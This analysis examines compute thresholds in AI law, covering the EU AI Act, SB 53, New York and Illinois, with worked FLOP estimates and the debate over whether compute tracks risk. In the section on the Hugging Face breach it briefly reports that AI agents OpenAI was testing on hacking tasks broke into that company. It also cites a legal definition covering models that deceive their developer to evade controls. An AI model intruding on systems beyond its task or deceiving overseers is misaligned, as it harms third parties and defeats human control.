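| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | All training compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model produces language, or images or video from text | Training compute | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
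| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original model's compute | Compute for the alteration | A provider's duties, some of them limited to the alteration |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Report at release; incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere |
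| California, New York and Illinois | Also more than $500 million in revenue | Gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year | Safety framework and risk summaries; disclosure statement in New York and Illinois; audit in Illinois |

None of these numbers makes a model illegal. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model helps create a biological weapon. Crossing 10²⁶ operations doesn't establish that a model poses such a risk, but the developer then has to publish information about the model and, if the developer is large enough, set its own capability thresholds and assess the model against them.

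The AI Act comes closer to calling a model dangerous, because it applies the label "systemic risk" to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Act presumes only that these models are as capable as their most advanced competitors, and providers may still sell them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the states' approach. It argues that governments should begin by requiring developers to disclose information, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The California Legislature left open the possibility that models below its threshold are dangerous. It found that models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

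### Calculating the compute of Llama 3.1

The usual estimate for a language model multiplies its size by the amount of text used to train it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the formula should include only the parameters in use.

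Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU limit but less than two-fifths of the American one. Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission says the EU's lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the same formula, that amount is about 17 trillion tokens.

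A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds of training × maximum operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose some speed while waiting for data or for one another.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used, and Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the hardware estimate is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the formula gave. Restarts after failures might explain some of the difference, or average utilisation over the whole period might have been lower than 40%.

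Both estimates put the model well above the EU limit and well below the American one, so the difference doesn't matter here. But a developer whose two estimates were 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.05 × 10²⁶ would be exempt from California's SB 53 under one method and covered under the other. The law doesn't specify a method. An annex to the EU guidelines covers both, as the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches.

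People can also make honest mistakes with the hardware method. Nvidia advertises a second speed for the H100, about twice as high, for calculations that can skip certain zeros. Someone who combined that speed with 40% utilisation would get 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, which is twice the correct answer and not far below California's threshold.

### What goes into the total

Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens cover only its pretraining. The three state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The preamble to the AI Act counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples, but it should count because its purpose is to improve capabilities.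 None of the laws counts test-time compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions.

The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Developers mostly train models with floating-point arithmetic, so this difference rarely matters now, but it would if they switched to integer arithmetic.

Synthetic data makes a larger difference. None of the state laws mentions it. Suppose a company uses a model with a trillion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of text, and then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on that text. This is one form of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Training the small model takes

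6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the large model is no longer learning:

2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the company counts only the training, the small model is well below the EU limit. If it includes the synthetic data, as the preamble requires, the total is 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. The model is below the American states' limit either way.

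Neither total includes the compute used to train the large model, although the small one has inherited some of its abilities. The European Commission accepts that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it treats whatever a provider develops from a large pretraining run as the same model. If this covers distilled models, the large model's training compute would count towards the small model's total, but a company could argue that it had trained a new network from scratch.

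The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped that provision when it replaced the text with one based on California's law.

The total can also include work by two companies. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another downloads it and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If a single company had done all this training, California's SB 53 would clearly cover it. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶ FLOP. On the most natural reading, neither has duties under SB 53 or under New York's law, which has the same wording.

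The Illinois legislature left those words out and referred to anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" above the limit. The state would therefore have a better argument that the second company is covered, though a court might still decide that the company had not done enough of the training itself. The original model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first company has the systemic-risk duties there. The second company used 22% as much compute as the original training, which is less than a third, so the Commission would not normally treat it as a provider.

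### Who does the calculation, and when

The EU asks for an estimate before training starts. The European Commission reasons that companies plan large pretraining runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can predict roughly how much compute they will use. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain its method.

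A provider that expects to stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must still keep counting. Although the preamble to the AI Act refers to work before deployment, the Commission wants providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life. A company that planned to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later added 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ and would then have to notify the Commission.

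California does not require anyone to report a compute figure. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, and it must determine for itself that it qualifies. Most of its duties begin later, when it releases the model or an incident occurs. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering, among other things, how easily outsiders could check whether a company is covered.

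Outsiders will be able to see a little more in New York. Large frontier developers there must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act doesn't require it to include training compute, though the office can ask for more information. The public will see which companies consider themselves covered, but not how they worked it out. A company that miscounts and wrongly decides it is exempt would not appear on the list.

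The closest these laws come to a prohibition is a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. New York can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, a very small amount for a business with at least $500 million in revenue.

### Earlier American limits

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the figure of 10²⁶ into American policy. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests for any model above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

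President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The AI order he signed three days later contained no compute limit, so the main successors to Biden's number are in state laws.

The lower limit for biology has no equivalent in those laws. A month after the revocation, the Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twenty times the order's biological limit. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but no state law would have required them to report on the model even if they had included them. Evo 2's training compute is far below 10²⁶ FLOP, and even a much larger model trained only on DNA might not count as a foundation model under SB 53, which requires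 broad training data and a general design. The EU's indicator would not cover Evo 2 either, because the model doesn't produce language, images or video.

In 2024, California's legislature tried to go beyond reporting requirements with SB 1047. According to AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

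Because the bill required both conditions, cheaper computing would have exempted larger models. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, which costs $100 million at about $1.40 an hour. If the price had fallen to 70 cents, a company could have used twice as much compute to train a model before the bill applied.

SB 1047 used numerical thresholds to define which models it covered, but an open-ended standard to restrict their release. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models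 might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It kept the limit of 10²⁶ but replaced training cost with the developer's revenue, which it uses only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. It also replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with requirements to publish and report. Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, which misses the same small models.

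A federal bill with the same limit would be stricter than any of the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Congress has not passed the bill, and another proposal would lower the American limit to 10²⁵.

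## How closely does training compute track dangerous capability?

Every compute limit in these laws is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. This holds up well for comparisons between very small and very large models, but much less well among models close to a legal limit, where developers' data, algorithms and post-training can matter more than the amount of compute.

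### The arguments of 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for using compute as a proxy. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developer adds compute. Models with lower error have tended to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its failures also matter more because people will use it more widely and rely on it more.

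Compute is also practical to use, because developers can estimate it in advance and companies that rent out chips could confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. Heim and Koessler accept that direct measures of capability would track risk better, so they would use compute only to select models for testing, then use the test results to help decide which safeguards a developer needs. A regulator could also require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

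Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. Scaling laws are poor predictors of which abilities a model will acquire. Developers can also improve a model with better data, or by giving it tools and more time to answer, and much of this adds little or nothing to training compute.

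One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released seven months earlier with about 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size, because Meta trained its model on about four times as much text. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴, though Falcon may have been inefficient even for its time.

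Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Using a threshold only to trigger tests addresses half of her objection, but the threshold would still miss dangerous models below the limit.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is now dated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its official compute count barely changed.

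### When the smaller model was more dangerous

Developers soon began to spend far more compute after pretraining. Elon Musk's xAI said it trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove what caused the acceleration, but a law that counted only pretraining compute would miss whatever reinforcement learning contributed.

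Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI getting better returns from extensive post-training of a smaller model than from making the model larger. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so the drop may be temporary.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, but later decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "high" risk, even though GPT-5 used less training compute. The second rating was a precaution, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. If a legal threshold had fallen between the two models' compute, a regulator would have examined GPT-4.5 and ignored GPT-5, the model that worried OpenAI more.

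Training compute is still a useful indicator of dangerous capability when models differ widely in compute. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with roughly 10²¹ FLOP, and no known post-training method would make it a useful adviser on laboratory work. A limit near 10²⁵ FLOP spares regulators from examining thousands of such models. But compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous when one took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10²⁶, even though a limit of 10²⁶ treats them differently.

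### How a fixed limit ages

If better algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs C₀ today will cost

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is close to a threefold improvement each year, and slightly faster than the nine-month figure cited earlier. Epoch has since estimated a sixfold yearly improvement, again with wide uncertainty. The table applies several rates to a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

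| Yearly improvement | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 3 years | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 years 1 month |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1 year 3 months |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1 year 1 month |

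At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls well below the EU's limit within three years. At the sixfold rate, it falls to less than five times the EU's much lower guideline for identifying general-purpose models of any kind. After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table give estimates that differ by a factor of about 90, so a legislature could not confidently write a schedule of future reductions into the law.

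President Biden's order introduced the American limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that stays just under that limit in December 2026 can match a model that would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods.

Recent evidence suggests the slower rates may be too low. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If progress follows the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency, and data contributes nothing, even a 60% share for algorithms implies that algorithmic efficiency improves eightfold a year.

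METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, because developers would make two years' gains in one. That is a large assumption, because METR measured capability and not the compute needed to reach it.

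All these estimates concern text prediction or general ability, not how much compute a developer would need to build a model that helps someone make a weapon. Selecting better computer code for training might greatly reduce the compute needed for programming ability without making a model any better at virology. The compute needed for a particular dangerous capability could therefore fall more slowly or more quickly than the table suggests.

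More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute limit over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the limit are harmless. And as computing gets cheaper, more companies with modest resources will cross it, so the law will become more burdensome and regulators will have more models to supervise.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the size of this second problem in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Their median forecast was that a relative limit, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year.

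A limit set relative to the largest training run gives regulators a steadier workload, but it can exempt models that are no less dangerous than those the law used to cover. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the largest run. If that run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁶, and the law covers a company that trains with 2 × 10²⁶. A year later, the largest run has grown fourfold, which raises the limit to 4 × 10²⁶. The company could then train a new model with the same compute and better algorithms, and the law would no longer apply. This makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the leading developers, but not if the concern is a fixed harm, such as help with a pathogen, unless society's defences improve as quickly as the limit rises.

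### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took considerably less. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong quotes him as saying that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training, which the American state laws also count.

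McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an important foundation for AI development, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

He did not give a figure for any individual model or identify the ones below 10²⁶ FLOP. He also did not say whether the totals include synthetic data or the training of larger models whose output the smaller ones learned from. No outsider has verified the claim.

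The word "most" also means that Anthropic's strongest models could be above the limit. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, says the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines of models, having used more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If those guesses are right, Anthropic's best models are also its largest, as scaling laws would predict.

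Nesov thinks the models below the limit probably include several versions of Opus, the line below those two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with special safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and it kept that level of protection for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If Opus 4.6 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, California's definition of a frontier model excludes it, even though Anthropic protects it against use in weapons-making.

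Anthropic would still be subject to California's SB 53 if any of its models exceeded the limit. But the law requires a company to publish a report only when it releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could legally release such a version of Opus without one.

The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compute without access to a company's records. Nesov had used prices and chip performance to estimate that the initial training of Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He has now lowered that estimate by changing his assumptions about the number format Anthropic used, how fully it used its chips and how much text it trained on. Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable estimates for recent models. Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify compute is sound in principle, but those outsiders would need to be chip owners or inspectors with access to the records.

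If Nesov's guesses are right, the limit may be becoming outdated at about the rate in the table. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods available later in 2026 are worth a threefold increase in compute. A company with those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the American limit.

### Did the limit exclude the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP left the incident outside regulation. If so, the threshold failed to cover a case of real damage, which would be stronger evidence against it than a benchmark score.

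The claim is hard to confirm because OpenAI trained the agents, and McCandlish says Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. If OpenAI's agents ran on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute limit did not exclude them.

California's definition of a critical safety incident could have excluded the breach anyway. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that injured nobody and caused no catastrophe would qualify only if it counted as such deception. Lowering the compute limit alone would not require companies to report such an event.

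California's Government Operations Agency proposed wider changes in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it published in November after consulting outside experts. The report calls for the state to set baseline requirements and expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of the recommendations at the top of the governor's announcement mentions training compute.

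The announcement says the baseline would apply to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) says it would apply to major developers of advanced models. If the second description is right, someone still has to define "major" and "advanced", perhaps with another numerical threshold. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

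### Anthropic's proposal to lower the limit

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended covering large developers' models from 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish says this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That would give the recommendation some credibility, but Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so the extra burden may be small.

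David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would raise costs for smaller firms and independent developers. He argued that large companies could absorb those costs more easily and would gain an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He also said that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems.

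Sacks is right that companies of modest size can afford to train at this scale, since 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million at $1.40 an hour for an H100 chip. A limit based on compute alone would cover any start-up with that much to spend.

But Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, which the state laws already define by revenue. California legislators raised their revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns of this kind, according to an analysis for a State Assembly committee. If the new law kept the $500 million threshold, a start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no new duties, unless a much larger affiliate brought it over the threshold.

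If a legislature instead replaced 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ in the definition of a frontier model, the start-up would have the reporting duties that apply regardless of revenue, but not the heavier duties or California's civil penalties. A law could avoid this burden by applying the lower limit only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and keeping 10²⁶ for the rest.

How burdensome the proposal would be also depends on the duties attached to it. In *AI #173*, thezvi describes the obligations in Anthropic's June policy framework as not ambitious. Publishing a short report might take a small company a few days' work, whereas a yearly independent audit like the one Illinois requires of large developers could take much more.

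Sacks and McCandlish also seem to disagree about how much compute frontier models use. Sacks says a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is far behind the leaders, while McCandlish says some frontier models took less than ten times that amount. They could both be right if the largest models take about 10²⁷ FLOP and some efficient ones are nearly as capable. Even with the hundredfold gap that Sacks describes, a fixed compute limit would not remain reliable for long. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match the current leaders in a little over four years. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take about two and a half years.

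The California legislature has made such revisions slower than necessary. According to the same committee analysis, the legislature struck out a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, so any change to the limit now requires new legislation.

### Dangerous models below the limit

Even a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss some very capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Reinforcement learning added more, but probably not enough to bring the total near 10²⁵.

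Distillation lowers the compute count further. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of about 800,000 training examples, then used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of that.

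Distillation may also explain part of Anthropic's disclosure. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute would understate the resources behind its abilities.

The scores of R1 and its smaller relative show that a developer can match a leading model in mathematics with less compute than the EU's limit, and that another model can acquire much of that ability with very little additional compute. They don't show that either model could help anyone build a weapon.

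A narrow biological model can be far below the limit for a different reason, since it needs no general ability. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, but training Evo 2 took only about a fiftieth of the compute specified in the American limit.

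Lowering the general compute limit enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover hundreds of ordinary language models. A separate, lower limit for models trained on biological sequences, like the one in Biden's order, would be more precise. Heim and Koessler rely partly on laws for other kinds of AI to cover risky models trained with little compute, which helps only where such laws exist.

### Harmless models above the limit

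Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran an exercise similar to the imagined experiment with novices. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and others with both the internet and Llama. Experts assessed the plans, and Meta found no significant benefit from using the model.

That result suggests that a model well above the EU's limit gave attackers little help in 2024, and it is more direct evidence about weapons than the model's training compute. It doesn't prove the model harmless, because Meta assessed its own product, the participants only wrote plans, and anyone can download Llama and train it further.

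The number of models like this will probably grow. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, more than a hundred models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and many may only answer customers' questions or summarise documents. The forecast may be too high, since it extrapolates from earlier trends in compute and other companies may learn to train with as little compute as Anthropic says it does. Fewer harmless models would then cross the limit, but more of the capable models would stay below it.

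## Would pretraining loss, benchmark scores or company size work better?

A compute limit goes out of date because developers keep learning to train better models with the same amount of compute. A law could avoid this by measuring the results of training, using pretraining loss for the first stage or test scores for the finished model. Alternatively, it could cover every company above a certain size, regardless of its models.

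### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and asked other developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". He suggests that developers might be able to go beyond a limit after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

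To calculate the loss, a developer takes text that the model has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is the average of 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, or about 0.77. Researchers call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is eᴸ, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

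A statute that limited log-perplexity to 0.7 would have to name the base of the logarithm, because 0.7 with natural logarithms is about 1.01 in base 2. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for one of its recent models, but Pachocki doesn't state the base. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which would make the perplexities about 2.48 and 2.14. If OpenAI used base 2, they would be about 1.88 and 1.69.

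The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the newer model gives the correct token a probability about 16% higher on geometric average. The OpenAI essay links small changes in loss like this one to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 a model began solving open mathematical problems that researchers had thought about for years. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

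Pachocki accepts that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The two could also be correlated partly because everything about AI models improves over time. thezvi raises this possibility without doubting Pachocki's account of the mathematical results. So a legislature could not claim that a loss limit of 0.70 would prevent models from helping with biological weapons, for example. It could defend the limit only as a precaution against abilities not yet identified.

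Still, loss has an advantage over compute. If a company finds an algorithm that trains equally good base models (models that have had no training beyond pretraining) with a third of the operations, some models that a compute limit was meant to cover will fall below it, but a loss limit will still cover them. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone for this reason. A developer can also measure loss repeatedly during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit, whereas it can test the finished model only after paying to train it.

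It would be harder to decide how far apart successive limits should be. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. If the minimum is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining gap. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes only 15%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits might allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

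### Measuring two companies' models with the same text

Different developers' losses aren't directly comparable because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokeniser, the program that does this, splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, and another company's splits it into 200. The two models predict the text as a whole equally well, with a total loss of 200. The first has a loss of 0.8 per token and the second a loss of 1.0. If developers may not go below 0.9, the first model breaks the limit and the second complies. Bits per byte removes the difference:

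bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes).

Both models come out at about 0.29. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's published chart may not correct for the change.

Bits per byte doesn't help if companies use different texts. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times explains. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one staff member says they use the company's code because they know it isn't public. A model that had seen the text in training could score well from memory. But the sample is small, and thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely.

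Code is also a poor test of models trained on other material. Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor proxy for their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A loss limit based on code would miss Evo 2 and other models trained only on DNA, which a compute limit also misses.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser, and OpenAI gave it permission to use the private code. Suleyman called this a special case and said that other developers might need to measure in bits per byte and use different test sets.

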